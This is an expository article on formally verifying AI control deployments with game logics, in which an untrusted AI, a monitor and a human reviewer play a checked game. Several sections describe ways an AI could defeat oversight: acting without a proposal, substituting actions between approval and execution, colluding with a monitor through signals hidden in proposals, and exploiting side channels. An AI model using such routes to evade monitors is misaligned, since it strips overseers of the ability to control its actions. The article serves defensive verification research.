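# When guarantees verified on a game model hold for a real deployment of untrusted AI

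## What is proved when a game model of an untrusted AI is verified?

AI systems now write and run code, operate computers and send messages for the people and companies that deploy them. These operators often cannot tell from the outside whether a system will stick to its task. One response is to treat the system as *untrusted AI*, which means planning as if it might be hostile, whatever its real dispositions are. The operators add safeguards, such as a second program that reviews each action the AI proposes or a person who has to approve the doubtful ones. They then ask whether the safeguards would hold if the AI did its best to get past them.

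Testing is the usual way to find out whether a deployment is safe, while formal verification aims to prove it. An engineer describes the deployment as a game, listing the players, the actions open to each, what each can observe, and what follows from every combination of choices. A model checker, a program that examines such a description exhaustively, then works out whether the operators can play so that harm never happens, whatever the AI does. A positive answer is a theorem about the game, and its value to the operators depends on how closely the game resembles the system they run. It also depends on which theorem was proved, since "harm can't happen", "we can prevent harm" and "the AI can't force harm" sound alike but are different claims.

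### Players, moves and strategies

*Reasoning About Strategies* (2011) describes model checking in three steps: model the system, write the desired property as a formula of temporal logic (a logic with operators such as "next", "always" and "eventually"), and check automatically that the model satisfies the formula. The classical versions of the method deal with closed systems, whose behaviour depends only on their own state, and check whether all possible runs have the property or whether at least one does. A deployed AI with people watching it is not closed in this sense, because the people make some of the choices and the AI makes others. The question that fits this case is whether one group of players can make choices that ensure the property holds whatever everyone else chooses. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduced a logic for expressing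 this question.

Their models are *concurrent game structures*. Each has finitely many players and states, and each state has labels for the facts that hold in it, such as "harm". In each state, every player has at least one available move. An outcome function δ takes the current state q and one move from each player and returns the next state, δ(q, j₁, …, jₖ). All players choose at once. Turn-based games are a special case in which every player who is not on turn has only one move, which is to wait.

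This definition contains assumptions about the world, and *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) isolates three of them. First, every group of players always has some joint action available, which for a monitored AI means that the monitor never crashes and so never lacks a move. Second, separate groups choose independently, so any action open to one group can be combined with any action open to another. The AI therefore cannot take away the monitor's option to raise a flag in the same step in which the monitor uses it. Third, exactly one outcome follows once everybody has chosen, so a "block" has a single, known result. An engineer who doubts any of these assumptions has to write the failure into the game as an additional state, move or player.

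A *strategy* is a rule that assigns a move to every possible history, which is a finite sequence of states that the game could have gone through so far. If each member of a group C follows a fixed strategy and everybody else moves freely, the runs that can still occur are the outcomes of those strategies. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ, where ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ is the coalition operator, is true in a state if the members of C have strategies such that φ holds on every outcome from that state. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues, 2025) gives the example ⟨⟨taxi⟩⟩G¬fatality, where G means "always" and ¬ means "not". The formula means that a self-driving cab can drive in such a way that nobody ever gets killed.

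*Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (Pauly, 1999) proposed Coalition Logic, which has the same operator for a single step of play. ATL, the logic of Alur and colleagues, applies the operator to whole runs. In both logics, the group needs one plan that works against everything the others might do, so the result doesn't depend on any estimate of the others' motives or habits. The opponents' moves may also depend on the history, so the formula covers an AI that behaves perfectly for a thousand rounds and attacks in the next.

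### The AI, the monitor and the human

A small game can illustrate all of this. The AI proposes an action, either benign or harmful. A monitor sees the proposal and either passes it, in which case it takes effect immediately, or flags it for a human, who blocks or allows it. The next task then begins, unless harm has occurred, in which case the game stays in that state.

| State | Who chooses | Moves and next states |
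|---|---|---|
| start | AI | propose benign → benign proposal; propose harmful → harmful proposal |
| benign proposal | monitor | pass → work done; flag → flagged benign |
| harmful proposal | monitor | pass → harm; flag → flagged harmful |
| flagged benign | human | allow → work done; block → start |
| flagged harmful | human | allow → harm; block → start |
| work done | nobody | → start |
| harm | nobody | → harm |

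The railway crossing that Alur and colleagues use as an example works in much the same way. A train asks for permission to enter, and a controller grants, refuses or delays it. The controller can keep out any train without permission, but once it grants permission, the train decides whether to enter. A pass from the monitor is like that grant, because nobody can stop the proposal afterwards.

The operators want to prove that ⟨⟨monitor, human⟩⟩G¬harm is true at the start state. The proof uses a strategy in which the monitor flags every harmful proposal and passes every benign one, and the human blocks every flagged proposal. If the AI proposes something benign, the monitor passes it and the work gets done. If the AI proposes something harmful, the monitor flags it and the human blocks it. Either way, the game returns to the start after three steps without reaching the harm state. The same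 reasoning applies to every later round, so no run ever reaches the harm state. The proof does not depend on what the AI wants, remembers or expects.

The human in this proof needs to see only the monitor's flag. Kurpiewski and colleagues require a player with a limited view to make the same move in any two states that the player cannot tell apart. A person who sees only the flag cannot distinguish "flagged benign" from "flagged harmful", so they cannot follow the strategy "block the flagged proposals that are really harmful". They can still follow "block whatever is flagged", and the theorem holds with that strategy. The monitor therefore has to do all the work of telling harmful proposals from benign ones.

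The formula does not require any work to get done, so a monitor that flags everything and a human who blocks everything satisfy it. The monitor and human cannot guarantee by themselves that work will get done, because the AI may propose only harmful actions forever. The formula ⟨⟨monitor, human⟩⟩F done, where F means "eventually", is therefore false. All three players can get work done if they act together.

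The word "can" matters more for a real deployment. The operator ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ expresses an ability, so the theorem stays true of a company whose reviewer approves every flagged proposal without reading it. To prove what will happen, the engineer has to delete from the table the moves that the operators undertake never to make: the monitor's pass on a harmful proposal and the human's "allow" on a flagged one. The formula to check is then ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G¬harm, where ∅ is the empty group. It is true when no run contains harm, whatever anybody does. This formula is false in the full game and true in the reduced one, but the proof now assumes the monitor's accuracy and the reviewer's diligence, which the full game left as choices for the operators.

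### How the model checker finds the answer

A model with seven states can be checked by hand, and the same procedure works for seven million. For a formula of the form ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G¬harm, Alur and colleagues' algorithm starts with the set of all states without harm. It discards every state from which C cannot force the next state to be in the set, then repeats this with the smaller set until no more states are discarded. The formula is true in exactly the states that remain. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) describes a current tool that uses the same kind of elimination, with a compact encoding that handles large sets of states at once.

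With the monitor and the human as the group, the algorithm begins with six states and discards none. From the start state, the AI can move only to the two proposal states, both of which are in the set. The monitor can flag a harmful proposal, and the human can block it from the state "flagged harmful". The algorithm stops after one pass, with the start state still in the set.

A more instructive check is whether the monitor can prevent harm alone, with the human counted among the opponents. The first pass now removes "flagged harmful", because an uncooperative human can allow the proposal. The second removes "harmful proposal", because flagging it leads to a state already removed and letting it through leads to harm. The third removes the start state, because the AI can choose to make a harmful proposal. The fourth removes "work done" and "flagged benign", and the fifth removes "benign proposal",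 which leaves the set empty, so the check fails. A failed check of this kind is useful to an engineer because the order of the eliminations shows the attack: the AI proposes something harmful, waits for the flag, and relies on the human to allow it.

When every player sees the full state, the time needed to check a formula grows only in proportion to the size of the game structure and the length of the formula. But the number of states is typically exponential in the length of the engineer's description, as Alur and colleagues note, so thirty yes-or-no variables can yield more than a billion states. Verification is much harder when players have only a partial view. The same paper shows that, in general, no algorithm can decide ATL formulas for such players if they may remember the whole history. Kurpiewski and colleagues restrict players to strategies without memory, which makes the problem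 decidable, though still hard. If an engineer models a realistic reviewer, who sees a summary and not the system, tools can therefore handle only smaller games, and the engineer will be under some pressure to simplify other parts of the model.

### Preventing harm, and being unable to force it

A safety claim about an untrusted AI can describe what the operators can do or what the AI can't. The first kind, ⟨⟨monitor, human⟩⟩G¬harm, means that the operators have a way to prevent harm. The second, ¬⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F harm, means that the AI has no way to force it. The second is appealing because it resembles what people usually mean by containment. *A Logic of Inability* (Wang, 2026) adds an operator for this kind of statement to Coalition Logic. The operator is true of a group and an outcome exactly when the group has no joint action that guarantees the outcome. Wang acknowledges that negation can already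 express everything the operator can, but introduces it to study which inferences about inability are valid, and some natural ones are not.

If the operators have a strategy that prevents harm in every run, then the AI has no strategy that causes harm in every run. If both strategies existed, playing them against each other would produce a run that both contains harm and is free of it, which is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) calls this law regularity.

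The reverse does not hold, because an AI may be unable to force harm even when the monitor cannot be sure of preventing it. Wang proves this with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails at the same moment and the result depends on whether the coins match. In a version with an AI, the AI picks one of two servers to tamper with while the monitor, at the same time, picks one to inspect. Tampering does harm only if the monitor inspects the other server. The AI cannot force harm because the monitor could inspect whichever server it picks, but the monitor cannot rule out harm because it always leaves one server uninspected. If the monitor chooses by tossing a fair coin, an operator who had verified only that the AI cannot force harm would have a correct theorem, yet on average half of the attacks would succeed.

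The two claims differ in the order of their quantifiers. If the AI cannot force harm, then for every action it takes there is some countermove that avoids harm, possibly a different one each time. For the operators to be able to prevent harm, they need one plan, fixed beforehand, that works against every action. Wang concludes that an AI's inability to force harm is not a complete safety guarantee, because "harm may still occur under some joint action profiles".

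In the game of the AI, the monitor and the human, the two claims coincide. That game is turn-based and the monitor sees the proposal before it has to act, so its plan can include a response to each thing the AI might do, such as "if harmful, flag". Alur and colleagues rely on an older theorem that in turn-based games either a group can enforce its goal or the remaining players can enforce the opposite. The claims no longer coincide when the monitor has to commit before it knows what the AI has done. A monitor that looks at a sample of the traffic, or that chooses which logs to read while the AI is still at work, is playing the game with two servers. Since real monitoring is often like that, the operators' claim is the one to verify. If a checker has established only the AI's inability, the engineer should find out whether the game was turn-based before concluding anything more from the result.

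Inability also depends on who counts as being on the AI's side. Wang shows that if a group cannot ensure an outcome, no smaller group within it can either, but that the converse does not hold. In the small game, neither the AI nor the monitor can force harm alone, because the monitor may flag a harmful proposal and the AI may never make one. Together they can force harm in two moves. The AI makes a harmful proposal and the monitor passes it, without the human ever hearing of it. When the monitor is itself an AI model, possibly a copy of the one it watches, the claim to check is therefore ¬⟨⟨AI, monitor⟩⟩F harm, which is false in this game.

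### Adversarial evaluation

The empirical counterpart of such a proof is *adversarial evaluation*. Testers take the running system, with its actual monitor and sometimes actual reviewers, and instruct, prompt or train an AI to attempt harm against it. They count how many harmful proposals the monitor flagged, how many of those the human blocked, how many got through, and how much benign work the safeguards held up. These frequencies cover the attacks that this AI tried on the tasks the testers chose, whereas ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ covers every strategy in the model, including ones that no tester would think of. But the evaluation runs on the system itself, including whatever the game leaves out, so the AI can find a move that nobody included in the model.

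Measured frequencies can be put back into a model as probabilities. Researchers have modelled such deployments as stochastic games, in which a combination of moves leads to each possible next state with some probability. For these games, Kurpiewski and colleagues use a version of the coalition operator that expresses whether a group can secure an outcome with at least a given probability, such as 0.95. Suppose the monitor in the small game is a classifier that flags each harmful proposal with probability 0.95, independently of the others, instead of a player with a free choice. The human can then ensure with probability 0.95 that a single attack fails. If the AI attacks in every round, the chance of getting through twenty rounds unharmed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, and it falls towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

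## How can one omitted action or channel undo the proof?

A verified game model may omit an action the AI can take. Adding that action can invalidate a guarantee but never establish one, so the omission can only make the operators look safer than they are. The model can also be wrong about who sees what, who works with whom, and the order of moves. Some of these errors leave "the operators can prevent harm" true while making the deployment useless.

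### Why a missing AI action errs in one direction

In Wang's definition for one step of play, group C can ensure φ if some joint action of C leads to φ for every joint action of the other players, who include the AI. Suppose the engineer extends a game G to G⁺ by giving the AI one more action, without changing the result of any combination that was already possible, and that φ is a plain fact about states, such as "no harm".

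If C can ensure φ in G⁺, it has a joint action σ that leads to φ against every response in G⁺. Every response available in G is also available in G⁺ and leads to the same state, so σ ensures φ in G too. The new action therefore cannot create a guarantee that G lacks. It destroys a guarantee if, for each σ that ensures φ in G, some response with the new action leads to a state without φ.

The same is true of whole runs. If the AI has more actions, the set of states left after the model checker's elimination procedure is the same or smaller. This set also determines which omissions matter. In the game of the AI, the monitor and the human, it contains every state except harm. Only the AI moves at the start state, so an action missing there breaks the guarantee if and only if it leads directly to harm. An overlooked shortcut from the start to "work done" would not affect the guarantee.

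The argument depends on the existing outcomes not changing. *Changing the Rules of the Game* (2025) contrasts two games with the same two players and the same two actions. In the first, the players get from state s to state t by choosing the same action, and in the second by choosing different ones. A plan in which both choose the same action therefore works in the first game but fails in the second. If an engineer discovers that "block" does something different from what was modeled, correcting the model changes an outcome, and the guarantee could then be gained or lost.

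A guarantee says that there is a strategy that works for the defenders, so adding a defender action to the model can create a guarantee but not destroy it. When in doubt, a cautious engineer therefore includes an action for the AI but leaves it out for the defenders. *Alternating Refinement Relations* has a similar rule for replacing one description of a component with another. If a component must meet its specification however its environment behaves, a refinement of it must not constrain the environment.

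### What a checker can find out about missing actions

*I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) extends ATL with operators that grant actions to players or revoke them. Its outcome function gives a result for every combination of actions, whether or not the players have those actions, and a separate list records which actions each player has in each state. Granting an action changes only the list, so it meets the condition that existing outcomes stay the same.

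They also prove that ordinary ATL formulas cannot detect an action that is absent from the list. Their proof uses two single-player games. The first has one state, where p is true, and the player's two actions, α and β, both keep the game there. The second has two states. In the state where p is true, the player can take only α, which keeps the game there. If β were available, it would move the game to the other state, where p is false. Every ATL formula has the same truth value in the p-state of both games. An engineer therefore cannot learn what a missing action would do by checking any number of ATL formulas on a model that omits it.

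If the engineer can list some candidate actions and their results, they can check them all together by giving the AI every candidate at once. If the guarantee still holds, it also holds when the AI has only some of them. Finding a small change that makes a given formula true is harder. Galimullin and colleagues show that deciding whether a suitable sequence of grants and removals exists within a fixed size limit is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Neither procedure covers an action the engineer did not think of.

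Formulas with one strategy operator inside another need more care, because the proof relies on φ being true of the same states in both games. That may fail if φ is itself a claim about what the AI can do, and an extra AI action can then create a guarantee for the human. An example is the claim that, from the state "flagged benign", the human can bring about a state where the AI can finish some work by itself in one step. This is false in the small game, because the AI can only make proposals. It becomes true if the AI gets a shortcut from the start to "work done", because the human can block the proposal and return the game to the start, where the AI can take the shortcut.

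The one-way rule still holds for nested formulas as long as every unnegated ability belongs to a group that excludes the AI and every negated ability belongs to a group that includes it. The rule therefore covers "The operators can always keep themselves able to stop the AI". It does not cover "The operators can keep the AI able to report a fault", because giving the AI more actions may make that formula true.

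### Four changes to the small game

Preventing harm is only half of what operators want. Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability*, observe that functional requirements usually concern the ability of authorised users to reach their legitimate goals, while many security requirements concern the inability of others to compromise the system. The table therefore includes a second goal, that the operators prevent harm and also get every benign proposal carried out eventually:

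⟨⟨monitor, human⟩⟩(G¬harm ∧ G(benign proposal → F done))

This formula is in ATL\*, the version of the logic in which one strategy operator can apply to several temporal conditions at once. The formula is true in the original game, where the strategy from the original proof achieves both goals.

| Change | What it alters | Can the operators prevent harm? | Can they also let benign work through? |
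|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | yes | yes |
| the AI can act without a proposal | action set | no | no |
| benign and harmful proposals look alike to the monitor | information partition | yes | no |
| the monitor acts with the AI | coalition structure | no | no |
| the AI can move between review and execution | order of moves | yes | no |

### An action that bypasses the monitor

Suppose the AI has one more move at the start, "act directly", which leads straight to harm. The checker again begins with the six states that contain no harm. Its first pass removes the start state, because the AI can now choose harm there. The second pass removes "work done", which leads only to the start, and "flagged harmful", which leads either to the start or to harm. The third pass removes "harmful proposal" and "flagged benign", and the fourth removes "benign proposal", which leaves the set empty.

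Neither the monitor nor the human has a turn between the AI's choice and the harm, so improving them would not help. The probabilistic version fails for the same reason. A classifier that flags 95 percent of harmful proposals cannot flag an action that the AI never proposes. The weaker claim, that the AI cannot force harm, is now also false.

### Proposals that look alike

This variant keeps the original moves and outcomes, but the monitor cannot tell a benign proposal from a harmful one. The error is in the *information partition*, which groups together the states that a player cannot tell apart. The monitor must now make the same move in both proposal states, and the human still sees only the flag.

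Blocking everything still prevents harm, so ⟨⟨monitor, human⟩⟩G¬harm remains true. But the operators cannot guarantee the combined goal, even if they remember the whole history. Suppose the AI makes a benign proposal in every round. To meet the goal, the operators must let one through at some point, say in round 40. If the AI instead behaves identically for 39 rounds and makes a harmful proposal in round 40, the operators observe exactly the same things, so they let the harmful proposal through too.

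The operators can prevent harm by blocking everything, and they can get all benign proposals carried out by passing everything, but no single strategy achieves both. An engineer who checked the two goals separately would find both formulas true and miss the conflict. Wang gives the smallest example of this pattern, in which a player has two actions, one leading to p and the other to q, and can ensure either but not both.

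The result also depends on the state from which the engineer checks the monitor's ability. Kurpiewski and colleagues distinguish *objective* ability, which requires a strategy that works from the actual state, from *subjective* ability, which requires one that works from every state the player considers possible. At "benign proposal", the monitor has the objective ability to get the work done, because passing succeeds from there. It lacks the subjective ability because it can't rule out that the proposal is harmful, in which case passing would cause harm. A checker that uses the objective definition in the middle of a round could therefore report an ability that the monitor can't safely use.

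The remedy is to give the players more information. Galimullin and colleagues show this with two robots that must move in the same direction to carry an oxygen tank to a patient. The patient is directly to their right, but one robot lacks the move "right". Granting it that move is not enough to get them there in one step, because they are still unsure where they are. They succeed once the grant also tells both of them their location. In the small game, letting the human see the full proposal would be enough. The monitor could then flag every proposal and the human could allow only the benign ones, although the human would have to review them all.

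### A monitor on the AI's side

Here the table of moves and each player's view of the game stay the same. The formula ⟨⟨monitor, human⟩⟩G¬harm is still true, but it no longer describes what the operators can guarantee, because it counts the monitor as a defender when the monitor is acting with the AI. The formula to check is ⟨⟨human⟩⟩G¬harm, which requires the human to have a strategy that prevents harm whatever the monitor does, rather than one that works alongside a monitor strategy chosen to help.

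This time the first pass removes "harmful proposal", because the monitor may let it through. The second pass removes the start, because the AI may make such a proposal. The third removes "work done" and "flagged harmful", and the fourth removes the remaining two states. The order of removal again shows the attack, which here never reaches the human.

*Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures* (2001) states that a group may gain power but does not lose any when it adds members. The original group's plan already works against anything the new members might do, so a guarantee for the smaller group is stronger than the same guarantee for the larger one.

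An engineer can run the check again for every smaller group of defenders. If a group still has a guarantee, the deployment would survive the defection of the defenders left out of it. In the small game, no smaller group has a guarantee, because neither the monitor nor the human can prevent harm alone. If every proposal went to the human regardless of what the monitor did, the human alone could prevent harm.

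This failure can happen without deliberate collusion. If the monitor is a copy of the AI and misses the same harmful proposals that the AI tends to make, the resulting runs are the same as if the two had colluded.

### A gap between review and execution

In the original game, a proposal takes effect in the same step that the monitor passes it or the human allows it. If approval and execution are separate steps in the real system and the AI can act in between, approving a benign proposal leads to a new state, "approved". In that state, the AI either carries out the approved proposal, which gets the work done, or substitutes something else, which causes harm.

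The checker now starts with seven states. In the first pass it removes "approved", because the AI can cause harm from there, and in the second it removes nothing. The start state remains, so the operators can still prevent harm, but only by never approving anything. The strategy from the original proof fails as soon as the monitor passes a benign proposal. The table shows the same two answers as for look-alike proposals, but a more accurate monitor would not help here, because the monitor's judgement was correct at the time. The operators would need assurance that what runs is what they reviewed, which amounts to removing the AI's option to substitute.

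*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Dependent Strategies* (Newman, Gerding and colleagues, 2026) develops a logic for this dependence on order. Each strategy operator lists players in sequence, and each player chooses knowing what the earlier ones have chosen. In the game with two servers, neither side can be sure of its goal when both choose at once. If the monitor chooses after the AI, it can always inspect the server the AI chose and prevent harm, but if the AI chooses second, it can always tamper with the uninspected server and cause harm.

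Newman and colleagues prove that a group never loses abilities when its members move later relative to their opponents. They also prove that under any fixed order one side can always force its goal, as in a turn-based game. An engineer who models the choices as simultaneous when the AI in fact chooses last would report that neither side can force its goal, in a game that the AI can win.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that no level of description is right or wrong in advance, and that the choice depends on which properties are of interest. A model can merge review and execution if nothing relevant can happen between them. This assumption is easier to see in the asynchronous models that Kurpiewski and colleagues use, where the private events of different components can occur in any order and components act together only in shared events. An engineer who writes review and execution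 as one shared event is asserting that the AI can do nothing in between.

### Side channels

A *side channel* is a route for information or influence that the model does not represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the assumption that players choose independently and a second assumption, that each chooses without knowing what the others have chosen. Even in a turn-based game, where later players see earlier moves, the model fixes what each player can learn and when. A side channel gives a player information it lacks in the model, or lets one player influence another that the model treats as separate. In the first case the model's information partition is wrong, and in the second its coalition structure is wrong.

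Jamroga and Tabatabaei (2016), in *Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity*, measure an information leak by what it enables an attacker to do. In their example, a bank asks telephone customers for their mother's maiden name, and a customer publishes an essay that mentions the maiden name of either her mother or her grandmother. Either essay violates *noninterference*, a strict standard under which outsiders can learn nothing about what insiders have done. But only the essay about her mother gives an attacker a sure way into the account, because the attacker can repeat that name when the bank asks for it.

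To test for a harmful leak, Jamroga and Tabatabaei compare the system with an idealised version. The actions and their results stay the same, but the attacker's observations are blurred just enough to restore noninterference. They prove that there is exactly one such version. The leak is harmful if the attacker can force a violation in the real system but not in the idealised one. The test covers only what the attacker can be certain of achieving, so a system may pass even if an attacker who has learned nothing could still guess correctly, for example between two possible names.

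Some safety guarantees, such as ⟨⟨monitor, human⟩⟩G¬harm, still hold if information leaks only to the AI and the actions and outcomes stay the same. This formula requires the monitor and human to have a plan that works against every possible sequence of AI actions, including those that a fully informed AI would choose. Kurpiewski and colleagues make the same point about their own definition, which lets the opponents use any strategy even if the group itself must act on a limited view without memory.

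An omitted channel that leaks information to the AI can break a claim that the AI is unable to force harm, if the claim was true only because the AI lacked that information. It can also break a guarantee that depends on chance. In the server game, a monitor that tosses a fair coin prevents harm with probability one half, whatever the AI does. If the AI learns the result before it acts, that probability falls to zero. Newman and colleagues show that in their logic, knowing the earlier players' strategies gives a player the same abilities as moving after them, so an engineer can also represent this leak by having the AI move last.

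Some logics include limits on what opponents can see and remember in the definition of a guarantee. *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit* (2018) assigns every player, including the opponents, a fixed type of strategy that sets these limits. Some formulas that are false under the standard definition are true under this one, because the opponents can do less. An operator who relies on such a result needs to know that the real AI can see and remember no more than its assigned type allows.

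Channels that carry influence are more dangerous to the operators' own guarantee. Jamroga and Tabatabaei mention an older security condition, *nondeducibility on strategies*, which accounts for an insider signalling to an outsider in a prearranged code. In the small game, the AI needs no separate channel to signal to the monitor, because the monitor reads every proposal and a proposal can carry a signal. The monitor might reliably flag harmful proposals in every test and pass only the harmful proposals that contain the signal. The model already includes this behaviour among the monitor's possible strategies, but a proof that counts the monitor as a defender only has to show that the monitor has one good strategy, so it can leave this one out. Once the AI can influence the monitor's choice, the engineer has to count both as opponents, and the guarantee for the human alone is false.

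## When does a result about an abstract game carry over to a more detailed one?

The game between the AI, the monitor and the human has seven states. A game that also included the text of each proposal, the tools the AI can call and the queue of flags waiting for the reviewer would have far too many states to check. Engineers therefore verify an *abstraction*, a simpler game that merges or drops details, and then want to apply the result to the detailed game.

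The one-way rule for missing actions applies only when the two games have the same states. Abstractions usually change the states, so they need a more general condition.

### A weaker defender and a stronger opponent

In a game between a component and its environment, a sound abstraction must restrict what the component can do and enlarge what the environment can do (Henzinger, Majumdar and colleagues, 2000, *Abstract interpretation of game properties*). If the weakened component still wins against the strengthened environment, the original component also wins against the original environment. In a monitored deployment, the component is the monitor and the human together, and the environment is the AI plus anything else the operators don't control.

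Both changes affect the step of the elimination procedure that finds the states from which the operators can force the next state to be in the current set. Henzinger and colleagues replace this calculation with an approximate one. The approximation is safe if it includes only states from which the real operators can force this, even if it leaves some of those states out. A successful check then carries over to the detailed game, but a failed check doesn't show that the real operators would fail, because they may have moves that the abstraction removed.

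They tried the method on a protocol converter and on a communication protocol from the Berkeley Wireless Research Center. The method uncovered a subtle bug in the wireless protocol, and they credit both the game-style specification and the abstraction with finding it.

### Merging two states of the small game

Suppose an engineer leaves out the content of proposals by merging "benign proposal" and "harmful proposal" into a single state, "proposal". In the original game, passing a benign proposal leads to "work done" and passing a harmful one leads to "harm", while flagging them leads to "flagged benign" and "flagged harmful" respectively. The merged state has all four of these steps, so the engineer has to decide which player chooses among them.

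This question doesn't come up in the usual way of building abstractions in model checking. *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games* (de Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan, 2004) describes the rule, under which the abstract model has a step from one merged state to another if at least one detailed state in the first has a step to a detailed state in the second. Under this rule, all four steps lead out of "proposal". It is the monitor's turn there, so it can always pick "work done". The checker then reports that the monitor can prevent harm alone by passing everything, but in the detailed game the same strategy lets the first harmful proposal through.

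In a sound merge, the monitor still chooses only between "pass" and "flag", and the AI decides which of the two possible results follows.

| | Usual merge | Sound merge |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's moves at "proposal" | go to work done, harm, flagged benign or flagged harmful | pass or flag |
| Who decides whether the proposal was harmful | the monitor | the AI |
| Can the monitor prevent harm alone? | yes (wrong) | no |
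| Can the monitor and the human prevent harm? | yes | yes |

In the sound merge, the operators flag every proposal and block at least the harmful ones. This strategy is cruder than the original, which passed benign proposals without involving the human, because the monitor now sees only "proposal" and can't tell benign proposals from harmful ones. It still prevents harm in the detailed game.

### Why ordinary simulation is not enough

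The usual merge satisfies *ordinary simulation*, a relation in which every step of the detailed game has a counterpart in the abstract one. Every detailed run therefore has an abstract counterpart, so claims about all runs carry over from the abstract game to the detailed one. For example, if no run of the abstract game contains harm, no run of the detailed game does.

Claims about a player's ability need more than ordinary simulation, which treats all players alike. It does not distinguish an extra step in the abstract game that gives the AI a new attack from one that gives the monitor a new defence. An extra defence can make the monitor look capable of preventing harm alone.

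Ordinary simulation also allows refinements that constrain the environment. For example, a design in which the AI cannot submit harmful proposals has fewer runs than the original game, so it counts as a refinement, even though its safety comes from removing one of the AI's moves. Earlier work in computer science handled this by requiring each component to accept every possible input. *Alternating Refinement Relations* instead rules out such refinements by modeling the environment as a player and defining a relation that depends on which group of players the claim is about.

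### Alternating simulation

An *alternating simulation* for a group C, from an abstract game to a detailed game, is a relation between their states. It pairs the two initial states, and whenever it pairs an abstract state a with a detailed state d, two conditions hold:

1. a and d have the same labels.
2. For every joint move of C at a, there is a joint move of C at d such that, for every joint move of the other players at d, there is a joint move of the other players at a that makes the two next states a pair again.

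If such a relation exists, C can bring about in the detailed game whatever it can bring about in the abstract one. The second condition is easier to follow as a contest between an antagonist, who tries to show that the games differ, and a protagonist, who tries to keep them matched. The antagonist moves for C in the abstract game, and the protagonist answers for C in the detailed game. Then the antagonist moves for the other players in the detailed game, and the protagonist answers for those players in the abstract one. The relation exists if the protagonist can keep the games matched forever.

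For the sound merge, C is the monitor and the human. The relation pairs "proposal" with both of the original proposal states, and every other state with the state of the same name. The labels to compare are "harm" and "done", since the merged state can't carry the label "benign proposal". Suppose the current pair is "proposal" and "harmful proposal". If the antagonist has the monitor pass in the abstract game, the protagonist has it pass in the detailed game too, and the detailed game moves to "harm". The protagonist then chooses for the AI in the abstract game and also picks "harm", so the labels match. Flagging works the same way.

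The usual merge fails this test. The antagonist moves the abstract game from "proposal" to "work done". From "harmful proposal", the monitor can reach only "harm" or "flagged harmful". Neither has the label "done", so the protagonist can't match the move.

*Observational Preorders for Alternating Transition Systems* (Demangeon, Dima and Varacca, 2023) gives a simpler definition of alternating simulation for two players, with a proof that when one game is related to another in this way, the agent can enforce in the second whatever it can enforce in the first. In one example, two games are related in only one direction. In the first game, the agent makes its only move and the opponent then picks between a state where play continues and a dead end. The second game has no dead end. Whatever the agent can enforce in the first game, it can also enforce in the second, but there is no alternating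 simulation in the opposite direction.

### Which formulas carry over, and in which direction

*Alternating Refinement Relations* considers ATL\* formulas in which every strategy operator is ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ and negation applies only to plain labels. It proves that an alternating simulation for C exists from the abstract game to the detailed game exactly when every such formula that is true in the abstract game is also true in the detailed one. Two examples of these formulas are ⟨⟨monitor, human⟩⟩G¬harm and the claim that the operators can always preserve their ability to stop the AI. Such formulas stay true when moving from a game that is harder for C to one that is easier for C.

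The direction is easy to get wrong, because for claims about all runs engineers say that the abstract model simulates the detailed one, whereas here the detailed game simulates the abstract one. The two conventions agree when C is empty, because the definition then requires every step of the detailed game to have a match in the abstract game, which is ordinary simulation. Ordinary simulation is therefore the right relation for ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G¬harm, the claim that engineers check after deleting the moves that the operators promise never to make.

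The alternating simulation also has to be for the same group of players as the claim. The same paper proves that a simulation for two players together doesn't imply one for either player alone, and that separate simulations for each player don't imply one for the two together. So if an engineer has checked what the human can guarantee when the monitor defects, they need a simulation for the human alone before applying the result to a more detailed game.

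Inability claims use a relation for the AI, in the opposite direction. The claim ¬⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F harm carries over from the abstract game if the AI can force in that game everything it can force in the detailed one. In turn-based games where paired states have the same player on turn, reversing a relation that works for the operators gives one that works for their opponents. Reversal does not always work when players choose simultaneously, so a game like the one with two servers would need a separate check.

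### The cost of checking the relation

For finite games, a computer can find an alternating simulation in polynomial time. The algorithm resembles the elimination procedure for formulas. It starts with all pairs of states that have the same labels, discards every pair that fails the second condition, and repeats until nothing changes. The problem is PTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time.

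A guarantee may carry over even when the check fails. If the formula has a single strategy operator in front of a condition on runs, as ⟨⟨monitor, human⟩⟩G¬harm does, a weaker relation called alternating trace containment is enough. It compares the sets of runs that C can enforce instead of matching the games step by step. But deciding whether it holds is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case.

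The polynomial bound is of limited help because the check's running time is polynomial in the size of both games. To run the check, an engineer has to write out the detailed game in full, but engineers usually use an abstraction because the detailed game is too large. Practical methods mostly avoid the check by generating the abstraction with a rule that guarantees the relation in advance.

### True, false and undefined

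When an abstraction weakens the operators, any guarantee they have in the abstract game also holds in the detailed one, but a guarantee they lack in the abstract game may still hold in the detailed one. De Alfaro and colleagues can both prove and refute guarantees with one abstract game by giving it two sets of transitions. A merged state has a *may*-transition if at least one of the detailed states it combines has that step, and a *must*-transition if all of them do.

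To prove ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ, the checker weakens the defender, C, by allowing it only must-transitions, and strengthens its opponents by allowing them every may-transition. To refute the formula, the checker allows C every may-transition and its opponents only must-transitions. If C still fails, it would also fail in the detailed game. If the checker can neither prove nor refute the formula, the verdict is *undefined*.

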